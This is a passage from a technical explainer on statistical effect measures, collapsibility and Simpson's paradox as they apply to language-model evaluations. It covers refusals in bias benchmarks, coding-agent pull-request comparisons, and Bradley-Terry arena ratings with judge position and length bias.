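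The case for the risk ratio and the risk difference rests on their collapsibility and on what they mean. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, use old trial data on blood-pressure drugs. Over five years, treatment cut the risk of stroke from 20% to 12% in a moderate-risk group and from 1.5% to 0.9% in a mild-risk group. The risk ratio is 0.6 in both groups and overall, while the odds ratios are 0.55 and 0.60. The risk differences are 80 strokes prevented per thousand people in the moderate-risk group and 6 per thousand in the mild-risk group, which shows where the drug does the most good.

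With a collapsible measure, pooling alone also can't make an effect differ between populations, whereas it did with the odds ratio for the two prompt sets in the previous section. If a treatment lowers every kind of patient's risk by 5 percentage points, it lowers the average risk by 5 percentage points in every hospital.

Colnet and colleagues prove that, up to rescaling, the risk difference is the only collapsible measure whose overall value depends on the subgroup effects and subgroup shares but not on the baseline risks. This can make the risk difference easier to generalize to a new population. In one of their simulations, with a continuous outcome, six patient features affect the outcome. Four are distributed differently in the new population, and only two of those four change the size of the treatment's effect. A researcher needs to measure only those two to predict the average difference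 in the new population, but all four to predict the ratio measures.

The dispute continues. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on combining trials of several treatments, calls switching to the risk ratio reasonable but repeats Doi's point that a common risk ratio can't hold across widely varying baseline risks. It keeps the odds ratio and tries to model the differences between patients within each study. It points out that the standard method assumes, usually without acknowledgment, that every study estimates the same conditional effect.

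### When a measure stays constant

Whether an effect measure is constant depends on how the treatment works. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Huitfeldt. An imagined trial forces some people to play Russian roulette once, with a one in six chance of death, and counts deaths from any cause over 28 days. The game changes the outcome only for people who would otherwise have survived, and it kills one sixth of them.

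| Death rate without the game | Death rate with the game | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Ratio of survival rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.5% | 16.5 points | 17.5 | 21.0 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 58.3% | 8.3 points | 1.17 | 1.4 | 0.83 |

The game is equally dangerous for everyone, but only the survival ratio (the ratio of survival rates) is constant. In 1958, Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, proposed a general rule that researchers should use the ordinary risk ratio when a treatment reduces the risk of a bad outcome and the survival ratio when it increases that risk.

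*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses penicillin to give biological reasons for the rule. Some people carry genes that make penicillin trigger a severe allergic reaction. If those genes are equally common in two populations, penicillin causes a reaction in the same share of people who would otherwise have had none, so the survival ratio is the same in both. Penicillin also prevents rheumatic fever in people whose throat infection comes from susceptible bacteria. If those bacteria cause the same share of would-be cases in each population, the risk ratio is the same in both.

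The choice of effect measure can change medical decisions. In an Israeli study, the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, was 3.2 times as high after the Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine as without it. A doctor who applied that ratio to a patient with a baseline risk of 1% would predict a risk of 3.2% after vaccination. If the doctor instead used the corresponding survival ratio, 0.999973, which compares the chances of not getting myocarditis, the predicted risk would be 1.003%.

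The rule depends on strong assumptions. The treatment must never cause the outcome in some people and prevent it in others, and whatever makes people respond to the treatment must be unrelated to their other causes of the outcome. Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge this, and they find no reason to expect any measure to be constant across a variable such as sex.

They also argue that this kind of mechanism can't explain a constant odds ratio. Suppose the share of people who would respond to a treatment determines the odds ratio, and two groups have the same share. The combined group also has that share, so it should have the same odds ratio. But Wermuth's result implies that pooling moves a shared odds ratio closer to 1, unless the treatment does nothing or the groups have the same risks. In those two cases every other measure is constant too. A treatment that added the same amount to everyone's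 log-odds would still have a constant odds ratio, but the share of responders would then have to vary with baseline risk in exactly the way that keeps the odds ratio constant.

### Averaging a model's predictions

Researchers can fit a model that adjusts for covariates and still report a marginal odds ratio, by averaging the model's predictions with and without the treatment as in the previous section. Daniel and colleagues use "conditional" and "marginal" only for the quantity that a study estimates, and "adjusted" and "unadjusted" for the analysis. The blog post *marginal and conditional are relative* makes the same distinction.

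Suppose an evaluator has 100 prompts of three kinds, and in the fitted model an instruction multiplies the odds of success by 4 for each kind.

| Kind of prompt | Number of prompts | Predicted success without | Predicted success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Easy | 20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Average over all prompts | 100 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

The conditional odds ratio is 4, while the two averages give a marginal odds ratio of 3.0, a risk difference of 27 points and a risk ratio of 1.65. The evaluator can therefore report all of these measures from one model.

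The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on covariate adjustment in drug trials describes essentially the same procedure for yes-or-no outcomes. Under the guidance, companies can express the result as a risk difference, a risk ratio or an odds ratio, and should choose the covariates in advance. Companies that want to base their main analysis on a conditional effect from a nonlinear model should discuss the plan with the agency first.

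Adjustment is useful even in a randomised trial, where the raw rates already give an unbiased comparison. Daniel and colleagues show that, in large samples, averaging the adjusted model's predictions estimates the marginal odds ratio more precisely than the raw rates do, provided the model is correct and the predictors affect the outcome.

Karlson and Jann (2023), in *Marginal Odds Ratios*, prefer the marginal odds ratio for most sociological work, partly because it has a single value for a given population, whichever predictors the model includes. A different mix of people or prompts can change that value. In a companion paper, *Estimation of marginal odds ratios* (2023), they also defend it against the average difference in probability, which tends to be small when an outcome is very common or very rare.

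Their comparison of the United States and Denmark gives a different result with each measure. They asked how much having a parent with a college degree raises a person's chances of getting one, after accounting for scores on a cognitive test. The conditional odds ratio is 3.4 in the United States and 2.9 in Denmark, so the advantage looks larger in the United States. The marginal odds ratio is 2.5 in both countries. The average difference in probability is 17 percentage points in the United States and 20 in Denmark, which reverses the order. None of these differences between the countries is statistically significant, so the data don't establish in which country the advantage is larger.

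### Which premises hold for prompts

Portability matters less when researchers can repeat the experiment. An evaluator can run the same prompt many times with and without an instruction, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. If the new prompts are available, running both conditions on them is safer than applying an odds ratio from earlier prompts. The evaluator can also check whether a measure is constant by computing it separately for easy and hard prompts.

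In the common case where every prompt runs equally often under both conditions, the averaged predictions of an ordinary logistic regression exactly equal the raw success rates, so the averaging procedure is unnecessary. It is useful when the conditions received different prompts, or when the evaluator wants results for a different mix of prompts.

Evaluators sometimes know an intervention's mechanism better than doctors do, and the mechanism can determine which effect measure is constant. Adding 1 to one token's logit before the model chooses its next token multiplies the odds of that token against all others by e, or about 2.7, whatever the prompt, so the odds ratio is constant. If a filter catches 30% of harmful answers regardless of topic, the risk ratio is 0.7 in every subgroup. A faulty tool that spoils one in six otherwise correct answers always multiplies the success rate by 5/6, just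 as a round of Russian roulette does to the survival rate. With a new system prompt or a round of training, no measure is guaranteed to be constant. Such a change may also help on some prompts and hurt on others, which breaks the assumption behind Sheps's rule.

Success rates on prompts, like risks in patients, must lie between 0 and 1, so no large risk ratio or risk difference can hold at every level of difficulty. For example, an instruction can add at most 2 percentage points to a success rate of 98%. Difficulty will therefore usually affect the risk difference, so the evaluator still has to measure difficulty. This weakens the advantage that Colnet and colleagues found for the risk difference.

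The conditional odds ratio has a different weakness. Daniel and colleagues note that its distance from 1 can grow without limit as a statistical model includes more causes of the outcome. Evaluations can reach that extreme when a language model always picks its most probable token and gives the same answer on every run. Each prompt's success probability is then 0 or 1, so the odds ratio for a single prompt is zero, infinite or undefined. Grouping the prompts by difficulty usually gives a finite odds ratio, but its value depends on how the prompts are grouped.

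Marginal measures depend on the population they average over, and prompt sets represent populations less well than patient samples do. Karlson and Jann used nationally representative surveys. Drug trials rarely recruit a random sample, but their entry criteria describe who could take part. A prompt set is often whatever its writers or a random generator produced, as in the GPT-2 test, where 15% of the sentences happened to mention keys. The marginal effect on such a set is an average over those prompts only. Reweighting them can make the set resemble another population only if it includes every kind of prompt in that population, a condition that Colnet and colleagues call overlap. When overlap fails, they suggest limiting the claim to the part of the population that the data cover.

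## Simpson's paradox and unequal mixes of prompts

An unequal mix of prompts can make the better model look worse, whereas non-collapsibility can only pull a pooled odds ratio towards 1. Suppose model A attempts 900 hard tasks and 100 easy ones, while model B attempts 100 hard and 900 easy.

| | Solved by A | Solved by B | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 270 of 900 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | +10 points | 1.7 |
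| Easy tasks | 90 of 100 (90%) | 720 of 900 (80%) | +10 points | 2.3 |
| All tasks | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | −38 points | 0.2 |

Model A does better than Model B on both hard and easy tasks, but solves less than half as many tasks overall. Hard tasks make up 90% of the tasks given to A and 10% of those given to B, so the overall comparison is mostly between A's results on hard tasks and B's results on easy ones.

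Switching to another measure doesn't remove the reversal. The risk difference, the risk ratio and the odds ratio all favour A within each group and B overall, because 36% is less than 74% on any scale. Non-collapsibility, by contrast, affects only some measures and arises even when both conditions have the same mix of prompts.

An unequal mix can also create a difference where none exists. If A had only matched B's success rates of 20% and 80%, A would have solved 26% of its tasks and B 74%. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* calls this variant Yule's association paradox.

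### Equal weights rule out a reversal

Let subgroup k make up a share wₖ of A's prompts and vₖ of B's, and let aₖ and bₖ be the accuracy of A and B in that subgroup. The difference in mean accuracy is

$$\sum_k w_k a_k - \sum_k v_k b_k = \sum_k w_k\,(a_k - b_k) + \sum_k (w_k - v_k)\,b_k$$

When both models face the same prompts and each prompt has the same weight for both, wₖ equals vₖ and the second term is zero. If A is more accurate in every subgroup, the first term is positive, so A's mean accuracy must also be higher.

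The first term compares the models on A's mix of tasks, and the second is the effect of the different mix. In the example they are +10 and −48 points, which add up to −38. A much smaller imbalance would have erased A's 10-point lead. Both models do 60 points better on easy tasks than on hard ones, so the lead disappears once B's share of easy tasks is about 17 percentage points higher than A's.

Testing both conditions on the same number of examples doesn't guarantee that each type of example has the same weight in both averages. Dai and Wang (2025), in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, recount a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients each. The first succeeded in 83% of patients and the second in 78%. But the second did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because 263 of its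 patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with only 80 of the first treatment's patients.

### How evaluations lose equal weights

An evaluator who runs a benchmark can give every model the same tasks. Records of real use rarely have this property, because users choose which model gets which task. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, studied 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, from five coding agents. Project maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests and between 22% and 28% of each other agent's. OpenAI Codex had a much higher overall acceptance rate than Devin, 77.9% against 61.6%, but Devin was ahead on changes to tests, 64.7% against 59.6%. (Public arenas, where visitors vote between two models' answers,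 can have unequal mixes too.)

In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a nearly complete reversal in 33,596 pull requests from the same five agents. They compared pull requests that credited a co-author, usually a human, with those that the agent had apparently made alone. Within most agents, maintainers merged the co-authored pull requests more often. Across all five agents combined, they merged 53.8% of the co-authored pull requests and 79.8% of the others, which makes human involvement look harmful.

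| Agent | Share of all pull requests | Share co-authored | Merged, co-authored | Merged, agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.9% | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 14.8% | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Devin | 14.4% | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Cursor | 4.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code | 1.4% | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |

Codex supplied most of the solo pull requests and had a high merge rate with or without a co-author. Weighting each agent's merge rates by its share of all pull requests gives a rate of about 70% for co-authored pull requests and about 61% for solo ones. Yu and colleagues call this a textbook Simpson's paradox, but strictly it isn't one, because Codex has a small gap in the same direction as the pooled data. They also doubt that co-authorship causes the remaining advantage, for reasons that depend on which further comparisons are fair.

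Filtering the records can also change a comparison. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with permissive licences. In their data, Copilot was ahead of Devin, 68.0% to 61.6%. Yu and colleagues included pull requests that nobody had reviewed and counted open pull requests as not merged. Their figures imply overall rates of about 43% for Copilot and 54% for Devin, which reverses the order. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found a similar acceptance rate for Copilot, 45%, which was the lowest of the five agents.

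Dropping refusals can unbalance a test that began with identical prompts. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with a history of mental illness, for example as tenants or co-workers. Seven automated tools scored the answers for bias. Two of the models never refused, but Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of its 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of its 60 about Americans. Each model received a third of the prompts about each nationality, but once refusals were dropped, Llama supplied only 12% of the answers about North Koreans and 25% of those about Americans.

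Putting the refusals back made the group that Llama refused more often look better treated, because the judge, built on the Mistral model, rated nearly every refusal unbiased. The judge had flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 4.96 times as often as answers about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 3.78. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias found in completed answers. Miscounting refusals can also distort the comparison. In a second set of prompts, about what action to take, a filter that missed curly apostrophes found 71 refusals instead of 91, and the ratio of refusal rates between North Korean and American prompts fell from 1.76 to 1.15.

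A few refusals can lead a study to discard a lot of data. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), which studied steering models towards a persona, gave an unsteered LLaMA model a personality questionnaire 15 times. The model refused 37 of the 1,500 items. The study discarded any questionnaire missing more than 2 of the 16 items for any trait, which left 10 of the 15. The model refused no items when it was steered towards a high level of a trait.

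Language models that grade other models' work also refuse. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) let judges answer "N/A" and left those items out of their scores. On one type of item, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL answered "N/A" nearly half the time. *JudgeSense* reports estimates from the answered items along with worst-case bounds, which show how much the missing items could change the results. If a judge answers 75 of 100 items and gets 60 right, its accuracy is 80% on those 75. Its accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 60% to 85%.

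**Longer answers.** A score that pools words, sentences or factual claims gives more weight to longer answers. Suppose models A and B answer the same 50 hard and 50 easy questions, and a grader checks every claim. A makes 18 claims per hard answer and 2 per easy answer, while B makes 2 and 18. If their accuracy per claim matches the success rates in the opening example, A gets 36% of its 1,000 claims right and B gets 74%. Scoring each answer separately and averaging over the 100 questions gives 60% for A and 50% for B. The pooled score ranks B higher because A wrote more on the hard questions and B wrote more on the easy ones.

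The same choice arises when each prompt is run several times and some runs fail. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, drops refusals, scores each short scenario, and then averages those scores, so a scenario with many refusals counts as much as any other. The study also tries pooling all valid answers, which gives scenarios with many refusals less weight.

A system may have no results in some category. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, labels a comparison "unsupported" if its target population includes a category that at least one of the systems never attempted. The evaluator must then narrow the claim or make assumptions about the missing results. If both systems have results in every category, the evaluator can use standardisation, which means averaging each system's success rates across categories with the same stated weights. In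 the opening example, equal weights for hard and easy tasks give A 60% and B 50%.

Huang also calculates how far the weights would have to move before the leader changes. If one system leads in every category, no choice of weights changes the leader, by the proof above. Huang applied the procedure to the ten highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Of the 45 pairs, 5 had a clear winner and 1 depended on the weights. In the other 39, the difference was smaller than two points or too uncertain to settle. For these agents, which were all tested on the same tasks, small or uncertain differences prevented a ranking far more often than the choice of weights did.

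The mix of prompts may matter more on broader benchmarks. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), pairs of models with similar overall scores differed by a median of 1.24 points overall, but by about 5 points within subjects and within skills. Because each model is better at some subjects, a moderate change in the subjects covered could change which one scores higher, without any Simpson's reversal.

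### Which table to trust

The arithmetic in the opening example doesn't establish that the subgroup results are always the right ones. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, distinguishes the reversal, a fact about proportions, from the paradox, which is people's surprise at it. He attributes the surprise to people reading the numbers as causes and effects. We are sure that a drug that harms both men and women can't help people as a whole. Pearl shows that this intuition is correct if the action doesn't change the subgroups' shares of the population. In that case, an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely overall.

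The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed in 1981 that the same numbers can justify opposite decisions. Suppose a drug looks better in the combined table but worse in the separate table for each subgroup. If the subgroups are men and women, and sex influenced who took the drug, the separate tables are right. If the subgroups are patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, and the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, the combined table is right, because splitting by blood pressure would hide part of the drug's effect.

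Under Pearl's back-door criterion, splitting the data by a variable is a valid way to estimate a treatment's effect if the treatment doesn't affect that variable and the split removes every non-causal association between the treatment and the outcome. A variable measured before treatment can still fail this test. If two hidden causes both affect it, one linked to the treatment and the other to the outcome, splitting by it creates a non-causal association between the treatment and the outcome.

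Subgroups in model evaluations often depend on the model's own behaviour. Suppose a laboratory tests a model on the same 1,000 dangerous requests before and after safety training, and sorts the responses into full answers and partial refusals.

| | Harmful before training | Harmful after training |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 400 of 800 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Partial refusals | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
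| All responses | 410 of 1,000 (41%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The harmful share rose in both subgroups but fell by half overall. This can happen even if the training made no response worse. Suppose the training turned 600 full answers into partial refusals, reducing the number of harmful responses among them from 280 to 70, and left the other 400 responses unchanged. The 600 had been harmful less often than the responses that remained full answers, so converting them raised the harmful rate among full answers. After the change, they were still harmful more often than the original partial refusals, so the rate rose in that group too.

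The combined table correctly shows the effect of the training. The proof doesn't apply to these subgroups, even though the prompts were the same, because the training changed the subgroups' sizes. Splitting the data by the topic of the request would be safe, since the model can't change the topic.

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell analysed in 1975. Berkeley admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. The University of Pennsylvania's teaching page *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments.

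| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Using the same department weights for both sexes, the University of Pennsylvania calculates admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. Men did slightly better in departments C and E, so the reversal doesn't hold in every department. Almost all of the women's 4-point advantage comes from department A, where only 108 women applied.

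Pearl's rule also shows why the case can't be decided from the numbers alone. An applicant's sex may influence the choice of department, so department isn't a background variable like age. The combined rates show that women as a group were less likely to get in. To judge whether departments treated the men and women who applied to them differently, we need the separate rates, and we have to assume that those men and women were equally well qualified.

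The coding agents raise a similar difficulty. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same project, Devin's 33.5-point advantage for co-authored work shrank to 1.6 points. That comparison is reasonable, because the project existed before anyone opened the pull request. Copilot still had a gap of 36.2 points, which fell to 4.8 among pull requests with more than one commit (a saved set of changes). This second restriction is harder to justify. It removes many unfinished drafts, which made up over half of Copilot's solo pull requests, but a human co-author may add commits, so it could also remove part of any real benefit. Only 38 solo Copilot pull requests had several commits, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

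Splitting the data as finely as possible can also mislead. Dai and Wang prove that, for any number of two-valued factors, there is a possible dataset in which the conclusion reverses every time another factor enters the analysis. In Pearl's imaginary example, students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again once the groups are also split by parents' income. An analyst can decide where to stop splitting only by knowing which factors affect which others.

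### Opposite effects on the same examples

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, the February 2026 bias study that uses the term "Simpson's paradox" broadly, trained three models to avoid gender bias. It used Direct Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other, on 7,694 pairs made from gender questions in the BBQ benchmark. The study then compared each model's answers before and after training on questions about nine attributes, including gender. Half the questions give too little information to identify a person, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half give enough information.

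For questions about physical appearance, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% to 77.8% | 47.3% to 72.5% | 68.7% to 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% to 43.3% | 68.0% to 88.2% | 62.8% to 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% to 85.7% | 66.9% to 75.6% | 77.5% to 80.7% |

The overall gain masks a real loss on ambiguous questions, but it is not a Simpson's reversal. The questions were the same before and after training, and the larger gain on clear questions outweighed the loss on ambiguous ones. The loss was also limited to a few attributes, as average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose by about 3 points in each model.

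Invalid answers changed the weights slightly. The paper defines accuracy as right answers divided by all questions, but its percentages match right answers divided by valid answers. Mistral gave valid answers to 1,471 of the 1,576 questions about appearance before training and to 1,575 after. Counting invalid answers as wrong raises its overall gain from 6.5 points to 11.0 and reduces its loss on ambiguous questions from 11.0 points to 7.6, without changing the sign of either.

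A study from November 2026 produced opposite effects deliberately. Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026), in *The Neighbour's Label*, examined tests in which a model reads five utterances of a dialogue and predicts what the next one will do, such as ask a question or confirm a booking. Consecutive examples from one dialogue overlap, so a careless split can put the previous example, with its right answer, in the training data or among the solved examples in the prompt. A model that copies this answer is right when the next utterance does the same thing as the previous one (a continuation) and wrong when it does something else (a transition). If π is the share of continuations, the effect on the overall score is

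$$\Delta = \pi\,\Delta_{\text{continuation}} + (1-\pi)\,\Delta_{\text{transition}}$$

One experiment randomised whether the previous example was in the training data of a simple word-based classifier. On AMI, a collection of recorded meetings in which 23.2% of examples are continuations and the rest are transitions, including the previous example raised the log-probability score by 0.221 on continuations and lowered it by 0.072 on transitions. The average effect, weighted by these shares, was about −0.004. A fine-tuned neural network showed no detectable effect.

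In another experiment, researchers gave two 7-billion-parameter language models four solved examples, retrieved for their similarity to the question. The examples came from a pool that either included earlier parts of the same dialogue or left them out. The researchers tested 600 continuations and 900 transitions from each of AMI and SGD. SGD is a set of customer-service dialogues in which 13.5% of examples are continuations.

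| Dialogues and model | Log-probability of right answer, continuations | Log-probability of right answer, transitions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.46 | −0.63 | −1.1 points |
| SGD, Mistral-7B | +0.55 | −0.76 | −3.8 points |
| AMI, Qwen2.5-7B | +2.58 | −0.55 | +3.6 points |
| AMI, Mistral-7B | +2.40 | −0.86 | +2.0 points |

A change of +2.58 multiplies the probability of the right answer by about 13, yet overall accuracy moved by less than 4 points in every row. This is masking too. The models answered the same questions with and without the leak, and the dialogue itself determines which questions are continuations, so the models couldn't change the weights. (The small change for Qwen on SGD isn't a case of cancellation, because its accuracy barely moved in either subgroup.)

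The overall score is therefore a poor test for leaks. When Amini and colleagues split overlapping examples at random, the word-based classifier's overall score rose on AMI but fell on SGD and a third set of dialogues. They created all of these leaks themselves and did not re-evaluate any published system. Of the 78 earlier dialogue studies they reviewed, 4 had split their data this way, and the method was unclear in another 22.

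## Win rates and ratings from pairwise votes

Evaluators often show a judge, either a person or another language model, two models' answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, instead of scoring each answer separately. The best-known source of human votes is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote. A win rate is the share of such comparisons that one model wins. With dozens of models, any given pair comes up only occasionally, so leaderboards turn the votes into one rating per model.

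### How votes become ratings

The Bradley-Terry model gives each model i a score sᵢ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The difference between two models' scores is the log-odds that the first model beats the second. Software picks the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Many leaderboards count a tie as half a win for each model.

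Most leaderboards then stretch the scores onto the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

$$\text{rating}_i = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,s_i$$

On this scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

| Rating gap | Odds of winning | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 50 | 1.3 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 400 | 10.0 | 91% |

A rating gap is a log-odds, so pooling affects it the same way it affects an odds ratio. Suppose model A beats model B in 90% of votes on coding prompts and 50% of votes on writing prompts, with equal numbers of votes on each. The coding votes alone would put A 382 points ahead, and the writing votes alone would rate the models equally, so the average gap would be 191 points. But A wins 70% of the pooled votes, which gives a gap of 147 points.

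### A judge that favours the first answer

Language-model judges often favor the answer in one position, either first or second. When evaluators combine votes from several judges, they may give each judge a sensitivity, γ, which multiplies the difference between the models' scores. A judge with a high sensitivity votes for the better answer more consistently. Evaluators tend to treat a judge with low sensitivity as unreliable and may give it less weight or drop it. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a preference for one position lowers a judge's fitted sensitivity even when the judge responds to quality as strongly as any other.

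Let x be the quality advantage of one answer over the other, and let β be the strength of the judge's preference for the first position. The log-odds of choosing the answer are γx + β when it comes first and γx − β when it comes second. Evaluators usually try to remove the bias by showing both orders and averaging. If σ is the logistic function, the average probability of choosing the answer is

$$m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\gamma x + \beta) + \sigma(\gamma x - \beta)\right]$$

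For two equally good answers, x is 0 and m is one half, so averaging does remove the preference for one side. But it doesn't restore the sensitivity. Let D be the judge's net preference for the first of two equally good answers, meaning the probability of choosing the first minus the probability of choosing the second. The judge then chooses a given answer with probability (1 + D)/2 when it comes first and (1 − D)/2 when it comes second. These two probabilities have a variance of D²/4, and m(1−m) is 1/4. With position as the omitted variable, the earlier formula for a pooled slope gives

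$$\text{fitted sensitivity} \approx \gamma\left(1 - \frac{D^2/4}{1/4}\right) = \gamma\,(1 - D^2)$$

A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so 1 − D² = 0.36, or 36%, of its sensitivity remains. Suppose an answer is good enough that the judge would choose it with odds of 2 to 1 if position didn't matter. The position preference multiplies those odds by 9 when the answer comes first and divides them by 9 when it comes second, so the judge chooses it 94.7% of the time in first position and 18.2% in second. The average is 56.5%, or odds of 1.3 to 1, whereas a judge with no position preference would choose it 66.7% of the time. On the log-odds scale, 37% of the advantage remains, slightly more than 36% because the formula is exact only for answers of nearly equal quality. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for any mix of quality gaps,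 the fitted sensitivity is below the true one when the orders are balanced and the judge has a position preference.

They tested the formula on votes from 18 language-model judges on 990 questions. They used 594 of the questions to estimate the models' scores and each judge's position preference, estimating the preference from cases where a judge saw the same two answers in both orders. Holding these estimates fixed, they fitted each judge's sensitivity on 198 other questions, once without the position preference and once with it. The ratio of the two sensitivities was finite and positive for 15 judges. Including the position preference raised the fitted sensitivity for 14 of those 15, but only six of the increases were clearly above zero. The logs of the observed and predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.99, and on average the observed ratio was 1.03 times the prediction.

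The agreement was weaker for gemma-3n-E4B, one of the most biased judges, which kept 47% of its sensitivity although the formula predicted 38%. The three judges left out of the comparison had the strongest position preferences, with D above 0.9, and at least one of the two fitted sensitivities for each was zero. The test therefore provides little evidence about extreme bias.

Averaging the two orders in the real votes reduced Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity to 54% of its position-adjusted value and gemma-3n-E4B's to 71%. The median across the 15 judges was 93%, so most lost little. Across four datasets with 65,208 votes, accounting for position reduced prediction error (log loss) on new votes by 14% to 23%. In three of the four datasets, it also changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivity.

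Liu and colleagues conclude that low fitted sensitivity alone isn't evidence of an unreliable judge. But the corrected model doesn't recover the information lost to the bias. When two models are nearly equal in quality, a vote from a judge with D = 0.8 carries about 36% as much information about the difference between them as a vote from an unbiased judge with the same true sensitivity. An evaluator who pays for each vote could still have good reason to replace that judge.

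Adding position also moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts with answers from six older models. The corrected order matched a ranking based on 1,689 human votes, and the uncorrected order differed from that ranking only in the top two places.

That change may come from confounding rather than attenuation. If every pair of models appears equally often in both orders, a position preference mainly compresses the scores. If one model appears second more often than its rivals, the preference also directly raises or lowers that model's score, which is confounding. In an example by Liu and colleagues, a judge has a true sensitivity of 1 and a position effect of 1, and the better answer comes first 40% of the time. The fitted sensitivity is 0.53, whereas the formula for balanced orders gives 0.79.

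Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, found that claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first in a different set of MT-Bench judgments. They also estimated a slight preference for the second answer, though the confidence interval included zero. If the votes behind the change of leader had the same imbalance and preference, at least part of claude-v1's lead came from being shown second more often.

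### Length and style controls

Voters may also reward long or heavily formatted answers. Evaluators can adjust for length by adding the difference in length between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model as a predictor. The scores then estimate which model voters would prefer if the answers were equally long. This removes the advantage a model gets from habitually writing longer answers, but it can rescale the scores even if no model habitually writes more than the others.

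Suppose voters prefer A to B with odds of 2 to 1 when the answers are equally long, and being longer multiplies an answer's odds by 4. Each model writes the longer answer half the time. A then wins 88.9% of votes when its answer is longer and 33.3% when it is shorter, which averages to 61.1%. The rating gap is 79 points without a length control and 120 points with one, although neither model had a length advantage to remove. An evaluator who saw the gap grow might wrongly conclude that B had been gaining votes by writing longer answers.

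Rescaling all the scores by the same factor doesn't change their order, so changes in rank are better evidence than changes in gap size that a control has removed a real advantage. To compare gap sizes, an evaluator can average the controlled model's predictions for each pair and set the averages beside the uncontrolled win rates.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied style controls to about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Leaving out formatting should rescale the scores only slightly in this arena. Even if the five formatting features they measured always rose and fell together, the features' combined effect would have a standard deviation of only about 0.37 on the log-odds scale. By the approximation of Zeger and colleagues, omitting them would then shrink the scores by about 2%.

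Ranks changed much more than a 2% stretch could explain. Controlling for formatting alone moved mistral-large-2512 from 3rd to 24th. Adding controls for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48.

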